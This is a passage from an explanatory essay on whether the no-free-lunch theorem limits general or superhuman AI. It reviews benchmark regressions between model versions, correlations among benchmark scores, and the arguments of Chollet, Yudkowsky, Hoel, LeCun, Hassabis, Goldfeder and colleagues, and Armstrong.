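From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points. By this test, the newer model did better on 11.0% of the questions and worse on 10.3%, although another count in the same paper implies 16% and 14%. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, and the newer model did better on 15.3% of the questions and worse on 12.7%.

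Cacioli reports that Qwen had no more losses than chance could produce. But that check appears to test only whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance, not whether the changes are random. Among the questions where Qwen's results changed, the typical change was nine answers out of ten, which is far too large to be noise.

Llama 3.1 did worse than its predecessor in physics and better in law, while Qwen3 did the opposite. This is evidence against a fixed trade-off between the two subjects.

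A newer version can also do worse on a whole test. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, asked successive models to grade from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage is to a search query. In one method, the model gives the grade in response to a single prompt. In the other, it rates how well the passage answers a list of questions, and the grade follows from those ratings. The table gives the percentage of grades that matched human grades on one of their two datasets.

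| Model | Single prompt | List of questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 55.8 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.6 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.1 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 45.1 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 54.1 | 52.7 |

GPT-5 mini did much worse than GPT-4o mini with the single prompt but better with the list of questions. Under the single prompt, its grades still correlated with the human grades almost as well as GPT-4o mini's did (0.56 versus 0.61). It may therefore judge relevance nearly as well but use different cutoffs between grades. A new prompt might recover much of that loss, though it couldn't restore missing knowledge.

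One reliable loss on a benchmark is enough to show that X+Y doesn't dominate X, but finding no losses is much weaker evidence that it does. If a test of 1,000 randomly chosen questions finds no losses, we can be 95% confident that losses affect fewer than about 0.3% of questions of that kind. That limit doesn't apply to other kinds of questions.

A company can also keep the old model and use it where the new one is likely to fail, which makes the addition optional instead of built in. Sheng and Lu tried this by sending the 10% of questions that looked riskiest back to the old model. In three trials, overall accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points. The gains were small because it is hard to predict which answers an update has made worse, and the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one would have got right.

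### Benchmark scores that rise together

The same models tend to do well on most benchmarks. If most improvements came at the expense of other abilities, models that did well on one benchmark would often do badly on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated the correlation between models' rankings on pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. The median across pairs was 0.73, and it was nearly as high for benchmarks in different subjects as for those in the same subject.

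Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one weighted sum of benchmark scores, with a positive weight on every benchmark, accounts for about half of the variation between models. A second, much weaker pattern combines strength at acting as an agent with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fit it best were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

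*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found an even stronger common factor, which accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. This percentage isn't directly comparable with the earlier one because the models and benchmarks differ. On a set of four benchmarks, the common factor's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 onward. That could mean newer models are more specialized, but the 64% figure is based on only four models.

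Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to predict scores from a single number per model. Their formula for the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big).$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If this formula were exactly right, with every $\alpha_b$ positive, a model with a higher $C_m$ would score higher on every benchmark and so dominate every weaker model.

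The formula was fitted to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81% of the variation. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while the reverse was true of some Gemini models. So a model with higher overall capability can still score lower than a less capable one on a particular benchmark.

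The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method, with a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Some subjects also have their own indexes. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as would be expected of a model that scores 160 overall. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model can get a low overall score even if it is very good in its own field.

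Training can involve trade-offs between benchmarks even when their scores are highly correlated. Suppose two small models score 20 and 30 in mathematics and 30 and 20 in coding, while two large ones score 70 and 80 in mathematics and 80 and 70 in coding. The correlation between the subjects is 0.92, even though, among models of the same size, each point gained in one subject comes with a point lost in the other. Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

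The correlations also don't show that learning one task helps with another. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, where a single underlying ability improves performance on everything, and a "contingent" world, where the abilities are unrelated but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI sees the pattern in Claude's scores as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Even in that world, gains on some tasks need not cause losses on others, as long as developers can pay for enough data and computing power.

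### Gains on many tasks and gains on a few

An average score doesn't show how an improvement is distributed across tasks. If Y adds 5 points on each of ten tasks, the average rises by 5. It also rises by 5 if Y adds 50 points on one task and nothing on the rest, or adds 60 on one and takes 10 from another. Y dominates in the first two cases but not in the third, and the gain is general only in the first.

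*AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) proposed using correlations between tasks to distinguish general improvement from success in "pockets" of tasks. In a 2015 competition for programs that play unfamiliar video games, 23 programs played 245 levels. The average correlation between levels was only 0.106, so even the best programs owed much of their success to particular games.

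A second experiment shows how a simple trick can look like general ability. Hernández-Orallo generated 400 small random programs and ran them in 256 artificial worlds. Each world was a ring of cells containing 0s and 1s, which changed according to a fixed rule. Programs could move around and change cells, and they earned rewards for having 1s nearby. The average correlation between programs' results in different worlds was 0.125, perhaps because a program that just writes 1s does well in many of them.

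Hernández-Orallo then reversed the goal in half of the worlds, so that programs earned rewards for 0s. He notes that this change alone would have given every program the same average score, much as in the no-free-lunch theorem. To prevent this, he also let the programs observe their rewards and react to them. In a new set of 256 random programs, the average correlation fell to 0.004.

Writing 1s was useful across many worlds because they shared a goal, and it stopped being useful on average once that goal was reversed in half of them. Shared requirements may similarly explain part of the correlation between language benchmarks, since nearly all of them reward a model for understanding a question and answering in the required format. Harmon and colleagues found that much of the benefit of instruction training came from improving these same skills, which is a real gain on those tasks even if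 it isn't a deeper kind of reasoning.

### A shared preference for simple functions

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) offer a broader explanation of why one method can do well on many real problems. They argue that real data has a lot of structure in common, and that neural networks are biased towards the same kind of structure, namely functions with short descriptions. Nearly all the functions in the theorems' uniform average have no short description, but people rarely ask a model to learn them.

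In their experiments, networks designed for images could also compress datasets from unrelated fields, and language models favoured simple sequences even before training. "Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor", also from 2023, supports the claim about networks. The later findings that benchmark scores rise together fit the claim about shared structure but don't confirm it, because developers also train models on many kinds of task at once, which could produce the same pattern.

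The argument is a good reason to expect a single training method to work across many real problems, but it doesn't rule out that a particular round of training will make a model worse at some of them. In the tiny model, tasks A and B are extremely simple and one set of weights solves both, yet training on B alone still spoiled the answer to A.

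## The theorem as an argument against general or superhuman AI

Several writers have cited the no-free-lunch theorem as evidence that AI can't be general or can't far surpass humans. Their arguments involve three claims that are easy to confuse, and the theorem doesn't support all of them.

| Claim | Does the theorem support it? |
|---|---|
| No system is best at everything. | Yes, if "everything" means every possible task and the systems are non-repeating search methods with equal queries and no outside information |
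| Every improvement has a price. | Yes, under the same conditions, but the price may fall only on tasks that nobody will ever face |
| No system can surpass humans at everything humans do. | No, except for tasks where skill makes no difference |

The things humans do are a restricted set of tasks, and one system can dominate another on such a set unless the set is closed under permutation. A few human activities leave no room for skill. Nobody can expect to guess more than half the tosses of a fair coin correctly. If a lock is equally likely to have any of a million codes, anyone who never tries a code twice needs about 500,000 attempts on average. Given the same number of attempts, even a very advanced AI could only equal humans at these tasks. But this limit doesn't apply to medicine or plumbing, where past cases help with new ones.

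### Chollet's case against general intelligence

François Chollet, creator of the deep-learning library Keras, used the theorem in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI slightly better than humans at solving problems designs an even better AI, which then does the same. Chollet wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence" and cited the theorem as proof, since no algorithm can beat chance across all possible problems. In his view, intelligence is always specialised for a particular problem, such as being an octopus or being human.

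The theorem rules out an intelligence that beats chance on average over all possible problems, because premise 3 (that the theorem applies to the tasks in question) holds for that set. To draw any conclusion about the limits of intelligence in practice, Chollet needs premise 3 to hold for real-world problems, and the essay's appeal to the theorem doesn't establish that.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this objection in *Quickies* (December 2017). He described the theorem as the trivial statement that nothing outperforms brute-force search on random instances of a problem, and called its use in an argument about the limits of AI "not a promising sign". The objection doesn't apply to the essay's other arguments, that culture and environment limit what any single brain can achieve, because they don't depend on the theorem.

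Two years later, Chollet used the theorem more cautiously in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He noted that it assumes a uniform distribution over problems, which doesn't describe the tasks that matter in our universe. He therefore relied on evidence about people to argue that human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short round trip through a small number of points on a map. When asked for the longest trip, they do worse than one of the simplest computer methods, which always goes to the farthest unvisited point. People also handle two-dimensional puzzles well but can hardly solve four-dimensional ones.

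Chollet compares this with physical fitness. A fit person can climb mountains and play basketball, although human bodies evolved for neither. But no human body can survive on the surface of Venus. Human abilities are therefore general "only in a limited sense", and researchers who want to build general AI should say what range of tasks they mean.

This is a good argument against treating humans as the standard of complete generality. It isn't an argument that AI can't surpass them, and Chollet doesn't present it as one. He sees no reason in principle why human learning efficiency should be an upper bound, and thinks it may be possible to build systems that learn more efficiently or cover a wider range of tasks.

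### Degrees of generality

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answers Chollet's 2017 essay passage by passage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published the reply. Yudkowsky accepts that humans aren't general in an absolute sense, since they would do badly in a universe where the future bore no relation to the past. But he argues that the real world has a lot of structure, and that some methods can exploit more kinds of structure than others.

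Yudkowsky's main example is a coin that may be biased. One method always gives heads a probability of 73%, which is ideal if that happens to be the coin's true bias. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, learns the bias from experience. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives heads a probability of

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

This method's estimate of the probability of heads starts at 50% and rises to 5/6 after four heads and no tails. After a few hundred tosses of a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, it does almost as well as the specialised method. It also works for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time.

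Laplace's rule can't learn that tosses alternate between heads and tails. Its prediction stays near 50%, while a person soon notices the pattern. Solomonoff induction, which combines all possible programs, would learn any pattern that a short enough program can produce. Yudkowsky therefore ranks the four from least to most general: the fixed 73%, Laplace's rule, a human and Solomonoff induction. The ranking holds for the kinds of patterns the real world tends to produce, not for an average over all possible sequences.

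Yudkowsky adds that a more general method needn't do much worse than always predicting 50%, even when the coin is fair. Under the logarithmic score, if all of 1,000 tosses land heads, Laplace's rule loses 10 bits and always predicting 50% loses 1,000. Laplace's rule loses at most 4.7 bits more than always predicting 50%, which happens when exactly 500 tosses land heads. Averaged over all possible sequences, it loses 3.9 bits more.

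Chollet had also asked whether a newborn human brain could learn to control an octopus's body. Yudkowsky replies that a specialised brain may be able to learn something new, but more slowly. For example, a version of Laplace's rule that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails first gives heads a 73% chance. If the coin lands heads 7% of the time, the estimate falls to about 13% after 1,000 tosses and 8% after 10,000. The initial bias makes early predictions worse but doesn't prevent the method from learning. The theorem shows that every useful learner needs some bias, but not that the bias must be permanent or slow to correct.

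AISafety.info gives a shorter version of this reply, saying that a general AI has to do well in only one universe, which has plenty of structure. This answers an argument that relies on the uniform average. But structure may allow only a small advantage, as Everitt and colleagues found for search.

Yudkowsky has stronger evidence than the existence of structure. Human brains work much better than those of other primates in a very wide range of environments, including many that evolution didn't prepare them for. People can even work on the Moon, because the same laws of physics apply there. This shows that a large, broad improvement over one kind of intelligence is possible in our world.

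The same comparison, applied to chimpanzees and humans, tests any argument against superhuman AI. If the theorem prevented AI from surpassing humans at what humans do, similar reasoning would have prevented humans from surpassing chimpanzees at what chimpanzees do with their minds. Yet humans build rockets and chimpanzees don't. Anyone who thinks AI can't go much further than humans has to explain what changed at the human level, and the theorem contains nothing about that level.

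The comparison doesn't refute the claim that every improvement on some tasks makes a system worse on others. Humans are worse than some other animals at certain tasks, such as finding their way by echoes, and may well have lost abilities their ancestors had. The comparison shows only that such losses didn't stop humans from gaining an enormous practical advantage.

### Trade-offs as a law of nature

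The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that superintelligence, meaning an AI that would make humans seem like children or even ants, would be a free lunch. His argument rests on the principle that adapting a system to do one thing handicaps it at something else. He treats the theorem as one example of this principle, alongside others from evolution and engineering, but doesn't rely on it directly because it gives equal weight to every possible problem.

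Hoel's main analogy is an organism that is better adapted to every environment than the species already living there. It would have to withstand more heat than bacteria at deep-sea vents, reproduce faster than any bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can describe such an organism, but evolution can't produce it. Hoel thinks the same is true of a mind that is excellent at everything.

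The analogy supports the claim that no system is best at everything. But an AI could surpass humans at everything humans do without being the best at any of it. Suppose humans score 60 at designing proteins and 90 at folding laundry, and a different specialised AI scores 99 at each. A general AI that scored 95 at both would outperform humans at both tasks, though a specialist would outperform it at each.

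Hoel's principle rests on a generalisation from experience instead of the theorem's premises, so it needs evidence that trade-offs are common and severe among the tasks that matter. Hoel pointed to savants, who excel at one mental skill but have serious difficulties with others. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Hoel and to a similar argument by the writer Kevin Kelly, counters that people who do well at one kind of mental task usually do well at others, and that some savants have no notable weakness.

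This answer is weaker than it appears. Mental abilities, like benchmark scores, can rise and fall together across individuals even if each individual faces a trade-off between them, for example because some brains are healthier than others.

The reply's argument about biology is more convincing. Human brains have limits that have little to do with thinking. They can't use too much energy, they have to fit through the birth canal, and their nerve cells are already near the size at which random misfiring becomes a problem. Evolution also selected people for getting along in groups, which sometimes rewards bias over accuracy. An AI could trade away many abilities that a living body needs but its designers don't want, and still be better than people at science or engineering.

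An AI could also make some trade-offs temporary. If good memory interferes with creativity, a person has to live with one balance between them, but a program might switch between modes to suit the task. According to the reply, though, this kind of control would be difficult to build. The program would also have to recognise which mode suits the task, and language models have the same problem with optional tools.

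Another possibility is a mind that thinks like a human but thousands of times faster. Its extra speed, like that of the faster computer at the paper mill, is an addition that premise 2 leaves out, so such a mind needn't do worse than a human at anything.

Hoel now expects AI about as general as a human within his lifetime, but he still thinks superintelligence is impossible. The principle of trade-offs doesn't explain why one would be possible and the other not.

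### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 the dispute became a public argument between two leading AI researchers. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist and that human intelligence only seems general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the exchange that followed. LeCun's example was chess, which humans play poorly because they lack the speed and memory to examine many lines of play. He repeated the point two months later, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, adding that people think they are general because they can imagine only problems they can understand.

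Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted the theorem's implication that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problems it learns from. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, and so can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

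Hassabis's position is consistent with the theorem, which limits what a learner can infer about cases it hasn't seen. A learner with enough data will have seen every case of a finite task, so a table of answers is enough. When data is limited, the ability to run any program doesn't help much, because the learner still has to find out which program to run.

Chess is poor evidence against superhuman AI, because it shows that humans are far from the best possible players and that a machine can surpass them by a wide margin. LeCun doesn't deny that AI could become much more capable than humans, but he objects to the word "general" and to predictions that such AI will arrive within a year or two.

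### The 2026 paper on specialisation

LeCun set out the position at more length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a February 2026 paper he co-wrote with Goldfeder, Wyder and others. In reply to Hassabis, they argue that even if a brain could in theory compute anything, its finite memory, time and attention allow it to handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

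This is true of arbitrary problems. A table with an unrelated yes-or-no answer for every string of 300 bits would need $2^{300}$ bits of memory, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the same limit applies to every physical system, so it doesn't show that humans are close to the maximum.

Goldfeder and colleagues want a definition of the long-term goal of AI research to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They use the theorem narrowly, to infer that a definition isn't feasible if it covers literally anything computable. They compare seven definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and call only two infeasible. They criticise four others for describing something as "general" when it isn't, such as human abilities or economically valuable work, and one because nobody could fully assess it.

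One of the two supposedly infeasible definitions comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure covers all computable environments but gives simpler ones more weight, so the theorem's uniform average doesn't apply, and an agent can score well without being good in every environment.

The paper also restates the theorem in terms of energy. A system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at them. The theorem doesn't mention energy, so this is a separate argument, and it assumes that effort spent on one task is of no use for the others. But a child who learns to add can work out countless sums without having practised each one. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say training on several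 tasks can help when the tasks share a structure and hurt when they compete for the same capacity.

They conclude from this that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry is very unlikely to beat a specialist at either task. They make an exception for systems with specialised parts that send each problem to the right part, as some large language models do. To its user, such a system is a single AI that does many things well, so the exception covers much of what people mean by general AI.

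Ebtekar and colleagues give a reason to doubt that specialised systems usually perform better. Image-recognition networks with few built-in assumptions overtook older programs with hand-designed features, and networks with even fewer assumptions have since largely replaced them. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that this history concerns how much knowledge is built into a system, not which tasks it is trained for. They say a protein model may need less and less built-in human knowledge about proteins but still benefits from training focused on proteins. Both points can be correct, because a general learning method can produce a specialised model.

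Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that they can't. They would measure this intelligence by how fast a system learns new skills. Their paper therefore doesn't rule out AI surpassing humans at everything humans do. An AI that reached their goal would satisfy many people's idea of AGI, so part of their disagreement with Hassabis is about words. The rest is about whether researchers should expect one system to do everything or build many specialists.

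In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) uses the no-free-lunch results, among other arguments, against the idea that an AGI is a system that can learn any task from data. Majumdar concludes that anyone who calls a system generally intelligent should specify the tasks, how likely each one is, how to measure success and what resources the system may use. Without these details, the claim is undefined rather than false.

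That requirement is sensible for claims about average performance, which depend on how often each task comes up. A claim of dominance, such as "better than any human at every task on this list", requires only the list and a way of scoring, not probabilities.

Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can stop a system from counting as an AGI. How much this matters depends on what "small" means. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a change moves only 1% of the probability to other tasks, the average score can't change by more than 0.01. A system well above the required average would therefore stay above it.

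### Armstrong's intermediate view

Stuart Armstrong took a position between the two sides in a 2014 post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He called the theorems "uninteresting" as they stand, because nobody needs an AI that does well in every possible environment. But he asked whether a more relevant restriction might make it very hard for one system to do well in many real domains. For real tasks, he rejected the argument's premise 3 but looked for another reason to accept a similar conclusion.

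Armstrong illustrates the idea with a model in which an AI has separate scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence. The AI's power is the product of the three, so a very low score in one area greatly reduces it. Suppose the following designs take equal effort to build.

| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

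The most specialised design is the most powerful, even though the formula favours balanced scores. Armstrong also supposes that different kinds of intelligence are hard to combine. Combining a social specialist with a spatial specialist might give scores of only 21, 21 and 5, for a power of 2,205, less than the social specialist has alone.

The result depends heavily on this last assumption. If the combined system kept the best score of each part, it would have scores of 100, 100 and 5 and a power of 50,000. Armstrong acknowledges that networks of specialists, or a program good at writing other programs, could get around the difficulty, and he remains convinced that general intelligence is possible.

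One commenter objected that humans can specialise in hundreds of fields, such as chemical engineering, for which evolution never produced a dedicated species. This would be surprising if specialists were so much easier to produce than generalists. Armstrong answered that a minimum of understanding and planning achieves a lot. That may explain human success, but it also means that moderate general ability is very valuable.

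Armstrong suggests that AI could be dangerous even if general ability is hard to achieve. In that case, the most dangerous system might have very little general ability but an overwhelming advantage in one area, such as manipulating people.

His evidence came from the AI of the time. Programs had mastered chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and cars could drive themselves, but each system could do little else. That evidence is now much weaker, because the same models tend to do well on benchmarks in many subjects. In September 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues described general-purpose models that people use for increasingly arbitrary tasks.

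In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, considered AI models strong at code and mathematics and thought their reasoning kept getting more general. Vinyals said that seven years earlier he would probably have called such models AGI, though he thought they still could not learn from experience.

LeCun said in February 2026 that no robot could yet match a cat's physical skills. The theorem doesn't explain this gap or predict how long it will last.
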